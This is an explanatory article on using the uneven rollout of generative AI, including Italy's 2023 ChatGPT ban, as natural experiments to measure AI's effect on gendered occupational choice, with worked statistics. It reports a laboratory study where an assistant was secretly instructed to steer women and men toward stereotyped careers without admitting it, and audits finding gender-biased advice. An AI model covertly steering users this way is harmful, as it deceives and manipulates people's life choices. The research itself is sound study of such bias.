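# Natural experiments from the uneven rollout of generative AI, and what they can show about who enters which occupation

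## What is occupational sorting, and what makes a natural experiment?

Occupational sorting is the process by which different groups, such as women and men, end up in different occupations. Most nurses are women and most engineers are men, and researchers have argued for decades about how much of that comes from preference, schooling, discrimination or habit. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request, is a possible new influence. Students ask it what to study, jobseekers ask it what to apply for, and some employers use it to describe jobs and rank applicants. If its output reflects old patterns of who does which job, it may help those patterns persist.

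Comparing people who use AI with people who don't cannot show whether AI affects who enters which occupation, because the two groups also differ in age, schooling, field and much else. But generative AI did not reach everyone at once. Countries, schools and employers got it at different times, a few lost it again, and the models behind the services keep changing. Such an event is a natural experiment if it is outside the researcher's control and gives some people a treatment and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. However, most of these events change whether people have AI at all, while the worry is about the content of its output.

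### Measuring the result of sorting

The usual measure is the index of dissimilarity, D, which Kujundzic and Pieters (2025), in *Consistent Segregation Metrics*, credit to Duncan and Duncan (1955). For each occupation, take the share of all working women who are in it and the share of all working men who are in it, and note the gap without its sign. Then add up the gaps and halve the total:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left|\frac{W_j}{W} - \frac{M_j}{M}\right|$$

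Here W_j and M_j are the numbers of women and men in occupation j, and W and M are the total numbers of women and men in work. D is 0 when women and men are spread across occupations in the same proportions, and 1 when no occupation contains both.

Suppose there are only two occupations. Of 100 women, 80 are nurses and 20 are engineers; of 100 men, 30 are nurses and 70 are engineers. The gap is 0.5 in nursing (0.8 against 0.3) and 0.5 in engineering (0.2 against 0.7), so D is half the sum of the two gaps, or 0.5. Half the women would have to change occupation to match the men's distribution, with 50 of the 80 female nurses becoming engineers.

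Real values are close to this toy case. *Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Womens Work* (2026), from the US Institute for Women's Policy Research, puts D for American workers aged 25 to 64 at 46.8 out of 100 in 2024, the lowest value since the series began at 67.3 in 1972. Most of the fall came before 2000, and the index dropped by about two points between 2020 and 2024.

An important weakness of D here is that it can change even when nobody's path into an occupation does. IWPR splits each decade's change in D into a part due to changes in the gender mix within occupations and a part due to some occupations growing faster than others. In the 2000s, the first part lowered D by 1.74 points and the second raised it by 1.88, so D rose slightly even though individual occupations became more mixed. In a starker hypothetical example from Kujundzic and Pieters, the number of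 working women and the size of the female-dominated occupation both grow. D falls from 0.56 to 0.33, but the odds ratio, which measures how closely gender and occupation are linked regardless of group sizes, stays at 0.07. Anything that changes how many nurses or programmers an economy needs, including AI, can therefore shift D without affecting anyone's choice of occupation.

D also changes slowly, because it describes everyone in work. If careers last about forty years, each year's entrants make up only about a fortieth of the workforce. An event that raised D among new entrants by 4 points would raise it in the whole workforce by roughly a tenth of a point in the first year. A study of AI would do better to look at people who are choosing now, for example by measuring women's share of applicants to computing courses.

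### The feedback loop, link by link

The worry about AI and occupations is usually about a feedback loop. In this loop, a model learns existing occupational patterns from skewed training data and produces skewed advice or rankings of applicants. These influence who applies for and gets which jobs, and the results enter employment statistics and then the training data for later models.

A language model's gender lean cannot be inferred from its training data, so a version of the loop in which output simply copies input is wrong. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, a language model whose makers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They had each version write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender, and recorded which gender the model supplied. In the examples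 used to turn the raw model into an assistant, most of the 15 occupations appear mainly with men. Yet after that stage of training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times those of the raw model, and after two further stages they were 3.14 times. The raw model's occupational stereotypes persisted despite this general shift.

Skewed output can affect sorting only if it appears in something people act on, and there is plenty of evidence that it does. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that language models steered men towards engineering and women towards social policy when recommending degree programmes, and that women still got many social-policy suggestions when the prompt stressed a strong engineering background. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent language models 86,000 requests for advice on job negotiations,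 with the candidates identical except for gender. In the larger of their two experiments, all four models suggested higher salaries for men, by margins from $1,594 to $15,915. They also ranked parental leave and remote work higher for women and company shares higher for men. This advice is more about the terms of a job than which job to choose, so it bears on sorting only indirectly.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) studied rankings in *Who Gets the Callback?* by asking several open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for each of 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal. One model picked the woman 1.4% of the time and another, Gemma, 87.3%. When the researchers adjusted every model to pick women for half of the jobs, D across the recommended candidates still ranged from 21% to 38%. Gemma had the highest D, which shows that a model can favour women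 overall and still sort them into different occupations from men.

There is less evidence on whether people follow such output. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) found that people who wrote with a biased assistant more often recommended stereotypical careers for the person they were writing about, but this does not show that they would choose their own careers differently. Born and colleagues note that it would take behavioural and longitudinal evidence to establish downstream effects of the advice they recorded.

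In the rest of the chain, hires add up to employment statistics. These statistics, and the job advertisements, biographies and photographs that reflect them, enter later training data, though this takes years. AI-written text can also enter the next training corpus without anyone having changed jobs, so a later model's stereotypes do not prove that an earlier model affected who entered which occupation.

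A natural experiment on people can show at most one pass through the human part of the loop. Researchers can record what advice someone received (if that person shares their conversations or the researchers supplied the advice), where they applied, whether an employer hired them, and how the statistics changed. They would need an audit of the model to learn how training data became output, and access to the later corpus to learn how the new statistics became new training data.

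### Three channels from AI to occupations

Even in that middle stretch, AI can change who enters an occupation in more than one way. It can do so through its content, when a person acts on a recommendation or an employer acts on a ranking. It can also change demand for labour, which economists gauge with an exposure score, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that averages 0.741 for computer and mathematical occupations and 0.069 for construction and extraction. Both fields are mostly male, but when scores vary this widely across occupations, women and men will rarely have the same average exposure. If employers want fewer junior programmers, fewer people of either sex become programmers, and D changes.

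The remaining channel is changed beliefs about which jobs will last. In an October 2025 survey reported in Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 16% of American students (21% of men and 12% of women) said they had already changed their field of study because of AI's potential impact. Such changes can alter a subject's gender balance even if no chatbot has given anyone a stereotyped answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a computing course has 70 men and 30 women, that 21% of the men and 12% of the women leave, and that nobody joins. About 55 men and 26 women remain, so women's share rises from 30% to just over 32%. Frank and colleagues point out that employers' hiring also depends on what they expect of future AI, not only on the tools they have.

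Demand and beliefs are hard to separate because students watch the job market. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reported both slower hiring of entry-level software developers and falling enrolment in computer science. For studying the feedback loop, however, it matters more to separate both of them from the content of AI output. If a model had all of today's skill but its output carried no trace of who does which job now, employers would still need fewer people for some tasks, and students would still read the headlines and change their plans. But there would be no feedback loop, because the loop requires the old occupational pattern to be a cause of the new one, and only content can transmit that pattern. Shifts in demand and belief may well alter the statistics that later models learn from, but they would do so whatever the earlier models had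 learned about women and men.

The access effect is the whole effect of having an AI tool, including its effects through productivity, learning, job demand and advice. The content effect is the part due to what the tool's output contains about people and occupations. The two can have opposite signs. If AI tutoring kept enough women in computing to raise their share of applicants by 3 percentage points, while stereotyped advice lowered it by 2, the access effect would be plus 1 and the content effect minus 2. A study that measured only access would show the overall gain but not the harm from the advice.

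### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, finds that the term "natural experiment" has been used for real lotteries that someone other than the researcher ran, for events that resemble a lottery, and for almost any comparison of a treated with an untreated group. In one of her examples, state senators in Texas drew slips of paper from a bowl to decide who would serve two years and who four. In another, officials in Copenhagen picked four of the city's fifteen districts to try out local administration, choosing them to be representative of the city. The uneven arrival of AI is like the Copenhagen case, because regulators, companies and university managers had reasons for choosing who got it.

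Titiunik would not call such a case an approximate randomised experiment, because nobody knows each person's chance of treatment the way a researcher does in a randomised experiment. The outside event does provide a clear line between before and after, which lets the researcher check whether the groups were already diverging. The researcher still has to argue, case by case, that the reasons for treatment had nothing to do with the outcome.

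The standard way to compare outcomes before and after AI arrives is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. For example, if AI arrives in one region but not another, the estimate could be the change in women's share of applicants to computing courses in the first region minus the change in the second.

| | Before | After | Change |
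|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI arrives | 30% | 27% | −3 points |
| Elsewhere | 31% | 30% | −1 point |

Women's share fell by 3 percentage points where AI arrived and by 1 point where it did not, so the estimated effect of AI is a fall of 2 points. A share can fall because fewer women apply or because more men do, so a careful study also reports the numbers of women and men.

The −2 points is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of the event on everyone it covers, whether or not their use of AI changed. If the event changed AI use for only half of these people, and works only through that use, then the whole effect comes from that half, and the average effect on them is −2 / 0.5 = −4 points. Because the outcome is a share, this calculation also assumes that the event barely changes the number of applicants. The 0.5 is also a difference-in-differences estimate. For example, if AI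 use rose from 10% to 70% of people in the affected region and from 10% to 20% in the other, the difference is 60 − 10 = 50 points.

### What has to be true for the numbers to mean anything

Parallel trends is the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, even if they started at different levels, as with 30% and 31% here. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) illustrates it with American states that did and did not expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The assumption there is that, without the expansion, insurance coverage would on average have changed by the same amount in both sets of states. In the computing example, it means that women's share would have slipped from 30% to 29% without AI. If it would have fallen to 27% anyway, the true effect of AI is zero. Nobody can check the assumption directly, though similar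 changes in both groups in earlier years make it more plausible. One common reason it fails is a simultaneous shock, which is another change at about the same time that affects the groups differently, such as a wave of layoffs in a region with many technology firms.

The exclusion condition requires that an event affect the outcome only through the channel being studied. Reading the minus 4 as the effect of using AI assumes that AI's arrival changed applications only by changing who used it, and not through, for example, newspaper stories about programming jobs disappearing, which frightened users and non-users alike. Reading it as the effect of AI's advice requires a much stronger assumption, that the event worked only through what the output contained about people and occupations, and not through homework help, faster coding or a changed job market. An event that switches a whole tool on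 or off will almost never meet that stronger condition. It can identify an access effect at best, and better statistical methods can't isolate the content effect from it.

Non-compliance means that some people in the affected group do not change their use of AI, or that some in the comparison group do. The intention-to-treat effect is still valid, since it describes only the effect of the event, but the division that produced −4 now requires further assumptions. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2015), in *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences*, showed that the ratio gives the effect on a definable group of people only if treatment effects are, as Picchetti (2026) puts it in *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences*, stable over time and equal between the groups. Suppose the true effect is −4 for the 60% who took up AI in the affected region but −8 for the 10% who took it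 up elsewhere. The first group shifts its region's figure by −2.4 and the second shifts its own by −0.8. Dividing the difference of −1.6 by the 0.5 difference in uptake gives −3.2, which is smaller than the effect on either group. People who used AI all along cause a similar problem if its effect on them changes, as it may when models improve. Picchetti shows that these distortions disappear when a fair lottery decides who gets the treatment, but AI did not spread that way. According to *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024), one established version of the method also assumes that the treatment rate in the comparison group stays constant, which is hard to meet when AI use is growing nearly everywhere.

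A spillover is an effect of the event on people in the comparison group. Spillovers can occur because applicants compete for the same university places and jobs across regional borders, and talk to one another. If half of the 1-point fall in the comparison region happened because applicants from the AI region were crowding in, the fall there would otherwise have been only half a point, and the true effect where AI arrived is minus 2.5 points, not minus 2. Spillovers make the effect look smaller than it is when they run in the same direction as the effect, and larger when they run in the opposite direction.

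### Where the variation comes from

Four sources of variation in generative AI might supply the event. A country can ban a service while its neighbours keep it, as Italy did in 2023. Companies launch the same service in some countries before others. Schools, universities and employers adopt or forbid AI at different times. Providers also replace one model version with another, which may change the output while leaving access much the same. For instance, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of image models and found that the average gender bias in their pictures of occupations partly fell, while the pictures came to depend more on how the user worded the request.

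## How large an effect of AI advice should we expect to find?

A ban, a late launch or a new model version can reveal an effect of AI advice only if the effect stands out from the usual variation in what people apply for. In laboratory experiments, AI output has had a large effect on which careers people recommend. The effect on a country's application figures will be far smaller, because most people don't ask a chatbot and many who ask don't follow its suggestions.

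### An experiment in which only the content differed

The most direct evidence comes from *Contaminated Collaboration*, a laboratory experiment with 123 undergraduates, most of them close to graduating. Each read a short biography of an invented student and wrote a career plan for them, including a recommended occupation. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the name and pronouns. The experiment randomly assigned participants to write about the man or the woman, and to work without AI, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one.

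Both assistants ran on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, with different background instructions. The neutral one had instructions to base its advice on the person's experience and skills. The biased one had instructions to steer men towards typically male occupations and women towards typically female ones, without admitting it. Since the two groups had equally capable tools, the difference between them comes from the content of the advice.

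The outcome closest to occupational sorting was the stereotype congruence rate, the share of career recommendations that match the gender in the majority in that occupation. The researchers counted an occupation as male or female if that gender made up more than 60% of its American workforce. The rate was 45% without AI (18 of 40 plans), 39% with the neutral assistant (16 of 41) and 71% with the biased one (30 of 42).

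Advice that ignores gender can produce a rate below 0.5, so a rate that low does not mean that the plans went against stereotypes. Suppose an adviser recommends male-majority occupations to 60% of people, female-majority ones to 15% and mixed ones to the rest, regardless of gender. The advice matches the stereotype for 60% of the men and 15% of the women, so with equal numbers of each the rate is 0.375. The neutral group came close to this, with male-majority occupations for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. A rate of 0.39 is therefore roughly what we would expect from advice that ignores gender but favours male-majority occupations for everyone.

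The biased assistant raised the rate by 32 points compared with the neutral one and by 26 points compared with no AI. Both differences are statistically significant, but the size of each is very uncertain because the groups were small (about 40 each). The rough 95% confidence intervals are 12 to 53 points and 6 to 47 points, respectively. The 6-point gap between the neutral assistant and no AI could easily be due to chance.

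The biased assistant changed the plans for women far more than the plans for men. It recommended a female-majority occupation to 70% of women, compared with 15% for the neutral assistant, while the share of men who were recommended a male-majority occupation rose only from 62% to 74%. One likely reason is that the neutral assistant already recommended male-majority work to most people, which left little room to push men further. The share of sentences describing the person as independent or goal-directed also fell from 64.4% to 48.1% in plans for women, but did not change significantly in plans for men. A study that averages over women and men could therefore miss much of the effect on women.

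No participant reported noticing anything unusual. Those with the biased assistant rated its influence on their recommendation at 3.50 on a five-point scale, slightly below the neutral group's 3.71. So asking people whether AI influenced their career choice is a poor way to find out.

The students passed on most of the assistant's bias. When the researchers had the model write plans by itself, its congruence rate was 0.740 with the biased instructions and 0.351 with the neutral ones, a gap of 39 points. The gap in the students' own plans was 32 points, about five-sixths as large. That is probably close to the largest effect we should expect, because the students had to consult the assistant at least three times and were planning a fictional person's life. A person choosing their own degree has grades, interests and parents to consider. The experiment also covered only one model, which the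 researchers had instructed to be biased.

### How far do models lean without instructions?

The bias of ordinary chatbots is harder to determine. Dai, Ma and Wu (2026), in *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*, asked language models to rank 16 degree subjects, and then 16 occupations, for an undecided high-school student who was male, female or of unstated gender. Half of the options, such as nursing and education, require a lot of empathy, and half, such as mining engineering, require little.

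The results are in log-odds. A positive number means that the models tended to rank the high-empathy options above the low-empathy ones, and a negative number means the reverse. These are the values for requests in English, added up from the published coefficients:

| Student | Degree subjects | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 3.12 | 2.69 |
| Gender not stated | 2.66 | 1.67 |
| Male | 0.35 | −0.95 |

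The gap between female and male students is very large, and it was of similar size in Chinese. But the models knew nothing about the student except gender, and had to rank a list that the researchers had built around a contrast. A real conversation usually includes school subjects, grades and interests, and these leave a stereotype less to do. (They don't always remove it, as the engineering prompts in *Where Should I Study?* showed.)

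In the row for unstated gender, the models treated the student more like a woman than a man. By contrast, when the neutral model in *Contaminated Collaboration* wrote plans by itself, it recommended male-majority jobs for about two-thirds of both women and men. There seems to be no single default, so researchers measuring how a chatbot's advice affects sorting would also have to record what it recommends to users who never mention their gender.

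Some models are much less biased. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models from the Llama family, asking them 300,000 times to suggest jobs for a friend who had just lost theirs. All five showed some gender bias, but the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 was the least biased in every condition, and in one comparison it kept the same gender ratio across all the groups of occupations. Since people mostly use instruction-tuned models, an audit of models without that tuning may exaggerate the bias users see.

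These models are old now, but the negotiation advice that Born and colleagues collected suggests that newer ones have the same problem. Their models included GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in the larger experiment only a first name and pronouns indicated the candidate's gender. The odds that a model ranked remote work as more important for the woman were 2.32 to 1, and for parental leave they were 2.26 to 1. The salary gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, the model from the essay experiment, and ten times as large for Claude Sonnet 4.6. We can't convert these results into a shift between occupations, but they show that how much the advice differs by gender depends heavily on which model a person uses.

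To study sorting, we need to know how many percentage points more often chatbots recommend a stereotypical occupation in ordinary conversations than other advisers would. None of these audits measures this, so the 6 points used below is an assumption. It is well under the 32 points that deliberate bias produced.

### What does the advice replace?

People give stereotyped advice too. In *Stephen versus Stephanie?*, Lekfuangfu and Lordan (2026) asked British pupils aged 15 and 16 to recommend degrees and careers to an invented peer. The pupils were 11 percentage points more likely to recommend corporate law if the peer was male, and the degrees they recommended to boys tended to have a lower share of women than those they recommended to girls.

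The effect of a chatbot is therefore the difference between its advice and the advice the person would have heard otherwise. Suppose a chatbot leans 6 points towards the stereotype. Switching to it reduces the lean by 5 points for a pupil who would have asked a friend with an 11-point lean, but adds 6 points for a pupil who would have asked a careers adviser who ignores gender. With equal numbers of both kinds of pupil, the average effect is an increase of half a point, even though the chatbot gave all of them stereotyped advice. So an audit of the chatbot's advice can't show even whether the chatbot increases or reduces sorting.

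It isn't clear whether models or people are more stereotyped on average. In another part of their study, Dai and colleagues described characters who showed empathy and asked models and people whether each was more likely a man or a woman. Models answered "woman" more often than people did, by 22 to 50 percentage points depending on the language and the kind of empathy. But this tests associations, and a model that associates empathy with women may still give balanced advice. In the essay experiment, students who used the neutral assistant were, if anything, slightly less stereotyped than those who wrote alone.

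It is also unclear whom chatbots replace. In a 2026 survey by the British careers researchers at Prospects Luminate, 35% of A-level students had not used their school or college careers service during 2025. A chatbot may be the only adviser some of them consult. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that 22% of people asking Claude for guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family or professionals. Anthropic adds that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. A natural experiment such as a ban could in principle answer both questions, because it forces people back to their alternatives, but the answers would apply only to that place. The same chatbot could increase sorting where schools give good advice and reduce it where pupils mostly rely on one another.

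### How many people ask, and how many follow?

Surveys put the share of young people who consult AI about study or careers at between a fifth and a half, depending mainly on what they count:

| Source | Who | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Prospects' *A tenth of graduates change careers due to AI* | Respondents to a British graduate survey | Nearly a fifth had used generative AI for careers advice |
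| BDO's *Young people turn to AI & social media for career advice* | 2,000 people in the UK aged 18 to 25 | 29% used AI tools to inform career decisions |
| eSchool News' *Nearly half of high school students now use AI in college search* (2026) | American high-school students | Nearly half used AI in their college search |
| UCAS's *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026) | AI users among over 4,000 students registered with the UK admissions service | 48% had explored higher education with AI |

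The higher figures include people who asked only for facts, such as the entry requirements for a law degree. In the UCAS survey, careers and pathways came fourth among the topics students asked about, behind course information, recommendations of universities and courses, and entry requirements. Recommendations matter at least as much as careers questions for who enters which occupation, because a recommended course often leads to a particular occupation.

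Job seekers use AI more for writing than for deciding which job to pursue. Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026) reports that 33% of American students graduating in 2025 had used AI in their job search, most often for cover letters, interview practice and CVs. In Britain, Prospects Luminate's *1 in 5 graduates apply for more than 100 jobs* (2026) found that 73% of respondents had used AI at some point when applying. Someone who has already picked a job and uses a chatbot to improve their cover letter is unlikely to change occupation as a result.

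Career advice is also a small part of what chatbots do. People sought personal guidance in about 6% of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, and 26% of those conversations concerned work, or roughly one conversation in 65 overall. An event that removes a chatbot also removes all its other uses, including homework help.

There is less evidence on whether people follow the advice, and it is more contradictory. Coacci (2025), in *A quarter of Gen Zers have followed ChatGPT’s career advice*, reports that only 3% regretted it. But just 10% of the AI users in the UCAS survey trusted AI with important decisions. Among those who had used it to research higher education, 8% said they would probably drop a university after a negative response from AI, compared with 48% after a bad open day. These figures are self-reported, and the essay experiment gives a reason to doubt people's own accounts of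 what influences them. The true share who follow AI advice could be anywhere between that 8% and the five-sixths found in the laboratory.

### From 6 points to 0.2

Take as the outcome whether an applicant chooses a field in which their own gender is the majority, and suppose that about half of applicants do. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to be plausible in light of the surveys and experiments:

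| Step | Assumed value | Effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot recommends stereotypical fields more often than the advice it replaces | 6 points | 6 points |
| Applicants who ask a chatbot | 20% | 1.2 points |
| Of those, applicants whose advice the event changes | half | 0.6 points |
| Of those, applicants who follow the advice | a third | 0.2 points |

The third row accounts for non-compliance. When one service closes, some users switch to another or get around the block, and when a service opens, some people already have access. The final 0.2 percentage points is an intention-to-treat effect, and would mean that 50.2% of applicants chose a stereotypical field instead of 50%.

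Finding a difference of that size takes a huge number of people. For two equal groups, the standard formula for the number needed in each is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,p\,(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where p is the share of people with the outcome and δ is the difference between the groups. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, meaning that a study would wrongly report an effect 5% of the time if there were none. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.002, n is about 980,000 people per group.

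UCAS registers a little over a million students a year, about half the number the two groups would need together. The difference is squared in the formula, so an effect ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many people. The same calculation gives about 60 people per group for the biased assistant's 26-point effect, which is why a laboratory could find it, and about 1,100 per group for a 6-point effect.

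Detecting the same absolute change takes fewer people when the outcome is less common. If 5% of women apply for computing, detecting a change of 0.2 percentage points takes about 190,000 women per group. But that change equals 4% of the women who apply, a much larger relative effect than the same change in a more common outcome, so the smaller sample is only partly an advantage.

The best way to reduce the sample a study needs is to include only applicants whom the event affected. In the example, these are the tenth of applicants who both ask a chatbot and get different advice because of the event. The effect among them is 2 points, and a study that could identify them would need about 9,800 people per group. This is difficult because the study can't select people using anything that the event itself changed. Records of who used a chatbot for course advice before a ban would come close to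 identifying them, if a provider or school would share the records. Studying women separately would also help if most of the effect falls on them, as in the essay experiment.

### Why real events need even more people

The 980,000 figure applies to a single comparison between two randomly assigned groups. Difference-in-differences compares four averages, before and after in each group, and each has its own random error. With different applicants in each year, the study needs about 1.96 million people in each of the four cells, or 7.8 million in total instead of 2 million. More years of data from before the event reduce this extra requirement but don't eliminate it.

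Clustering is a worse problem, because applicants at the same school share teachers, local employers and fashions. A sample of 200 applicants from one school therefore provides less information than 200 applicants from 200 schools. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. With 200 applicants per school and a ρ of just 0.01, the sample has to be about three times as large.

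When the event covers a whole country or region, adding more people to the study may not help at all. Suppose that the share choosing stereotypical fields moves up or down by about 0.3 points a year in each region, for local reasons unrelated to AI. A comparison of two regions over two years includes four such movements, which together give the estimate a standard error of 0.6 points. That is three times an effect of 0.2 points, and it stays the same however many applicants the study includes. To detect an effect of that size, the study would need about 70 regions on each side of the comparison, with shares that move independently. Generative AI has rarely arrived or disappeared at different times in so many independent places.

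We could conclude very little from a null result in such a study. If the estimate were zero with a standard error of 0.6 points, the 95% interval would run from about −1.2 to +1.2 points, which includes the example's 0.2-point effect, an effect six times as large, and effects in the opposite direction.

### What a trial can do instead

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because the researchers assign the advice. Hertweck et al. (2026), in *AI and Study Choice*, registered a trial run from RWI, a German economic research institute, with a planned sample of 15,000 students who will finish school in 2027. All of them talk to a chatbot about their plans, and they are randomly assigned to three groups of 5,000. In the control group, the chatbot only answers questions, using verified sources. The second group also gets a short overview of the fields each student has named, including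 typical content, entry requirements and career paths. The third gets this overview plus specific degree programmes that match the student's interests.

Access to AI is therefore the same in all three groups, and only the information differs. This is the right design for measuring a content effect, but the trial does not randomise bias, since no group receives deliberately stereotyped advice. It can best supply the last row of the dilution table, how far people act on what a chatbot tells them. The researchers could learn more about sorting if they compared young women and men within each group and checked whether the chatbot offered them different programmes.

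If all 5,000 students in each group answered the final survey, the trial could detect a difference as small as about 2.8 percentage points in an outcome near 50%. The threshold doubles to 5.6 points for a change in the gap between women and men, because each group is split in two. The registry entry, dated May 2026, contains no results. The conversations were due to finish by August 2026, but the fields the students enter will be known only from a follow-up survey in September 2027.

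Wang (2026) registered a smaller trial, *Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in which 93 students in Shenzhen played the role of a job seeker and rated six jobs. In half the design, participants saw advice that the model DeepSeek had written beforehand, so everyone who got advice on a given job read the same text. The trial tests whether advice draws people towards jobs that fit their skills rather than their hobbies, not whether it affects women and men differently, and the entry has no results. But researchers could easily adapt the method by writing a stereotyped and a balanced version of the same advice and showing them to people who are about to make a real application.

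### From advice to occupation takes years

Even the German trial, which is fast for this subject, takes more than a year to show what its participants study. Occupations take much longer to observe. A British pupil who asks a chatbot about degrees in autumn 2026 will start one in autumn 2027 and, if it lasts three years, graduate in summer 2030. The UK's Graduate Outcomes survey, which Prospects and HESA's *What do graduates do?* (2025) draws on, records what graduates are doing 15 months after they finish. The pupil's first occupation would therefore enter the statistics in autumn 2031, five years after the conversation.

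It would be very hard to trace a job in 2031 to a difference in access that lasted a few weeks in 2026, because by then both the people affected and the comparison group will have asked many other models many other questions. University applications are also annual, so an event that begins after one year's deadline and ends before the next year's applicants start choosing may have no visible effect on them, however strong the advice.

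Researchers can look for an effect earlier, but the earlier outcomes say less about occupations:

| Outcome | Typical delay after advice | Relevance to sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for courses or jobs | Days | Low: shows interest without commitment |
| Applications | Weeks or months, once a year for most degrees | Fairly high: shows what people want before anyone selects them |
| Enrolment | Up to a year or so | High: closes off many occupations, but also reflects admissions decisions |
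| First job | Months for job seekers, about five years for school pupils | Highest: the occupation itself, though employers also choose |

Searches have low relevance, and they may also rise without anyone's plans having changed. When a chatbot becomes unavailable, people take their questions to a search engine, so searches for "nursing degree" may increase among both women and men. Degree applications look like the best compromise, since they come soon after the advice and people make only a few of them.

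Job applications are a less reliable measure, because AI has made them easier to send. In Prospects Luminate's survey, the share of respondents who had sent more than 100 applications rose from 8% to 13% in a year, and 33% of men were applying for as many jobs as possible, compared with 26% of women. Of those who sent 101 to 200 applications, 66% used AI to write CVs and cover letters, compared with 40% of those who sent 20 or fewer. If AI lets men increase their applications by a larger proportion than women do, women's share of applications will fall in every occupation, including nursing, even if nobody's preferences have changed. Counting applicants rather than applications would remove only part of this distortion, since a person who applies to 150 employers also applies to more kinds of job.

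First jobs avoid that problem, but by then the effect of the original advice has shrunk again. If half of those who chose a field because of a chatbot end up working in it, the effect of 0.2 percentage points on applications becomes 0.1 points on occupations, and the simple two-group comparison needs 3.9 million people in each group to detect it.

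## What did Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban reveal?

In spring 2023, Italy became the first Western democracy to block ChatGPT, and the service returned four weeks later. Economists have used the episode to measure how programmers and financial analysts work without the tool. They disagree even about whether inexperienced programmers got more or less done. No study appears to have examined the ban's effect on university applications, enrolment or hiring.

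### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company responded by blocking users in Italy. Most studies date the ban from 31 March, when the block began. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, when it told Fortune (2023) that it had met the regulator's conditions.

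Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, explain why the ban resembles an experiment. The regulator was enforcing privacy law, not reacting to ChatGPT's effect on productivity or to lobbying by a profession that felt threatened. It gave no warning, so nobody could prepare, and ChatGPT already had many Italian users. The regulator's later account of its reasons, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), supports this description of its motive. The regulator cited inaccurate information about people and the lack of any age check, but did not mention jobs.

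The end of the ban was much less of a surprise. OpenAI offered to meet the regulator on 3 April, and they talked by video on 5 April. On 11 April, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out the regulator's conditions and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet those required for lifting the ban. From then on, Italians had good reason to expect ChatGPT back within three weeks. Unlike a programmer with a deadline, a pupil wondering what to study in the autumn could wait that long without losing anything.

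### Did programmers produce less?

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub records the time of every public action, so researchers can measure output day by day in any country.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported results within three weeks of the ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on the Monday and Tuesday before and after the ban. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and reported that Italian output fell by about 50%. On an average day, only 2.4% of the users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile published a release, and the ban lowered that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points.

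That estimate is fragile. The three countries together had about 4,600 such users, with roughly 440 user-days with a release over the four days. The rough 95% interval for the fall is about 10% to 90%. Kreitmeir and Raschky also tested three broader measures of activity, and repeated all four tests for users who listed no organisation. Of the eight results, only this fall in releases was significant at the 5% level. Even if the ban had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. Over the next three working days, the fall in releases disappeared.

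The revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain and compared four working days before the ban (27 to 30 March) with four after it (3 to 6 April). The main outcome was now whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. On average 23.1% did. The ban raised this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −0.9 to +2.1, so there was no clear overall effect on output. However, Italians became less likely to close issues, which are reports of bugs and requests for changes.

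Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing any productive work rose by 1.9 percentage points from a base of 23.4%, though this increase is significant only at the 10% level. There is much stronger evidence that project owners accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions at the time, and that beginners lost time because they could not spot the errors. They add that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

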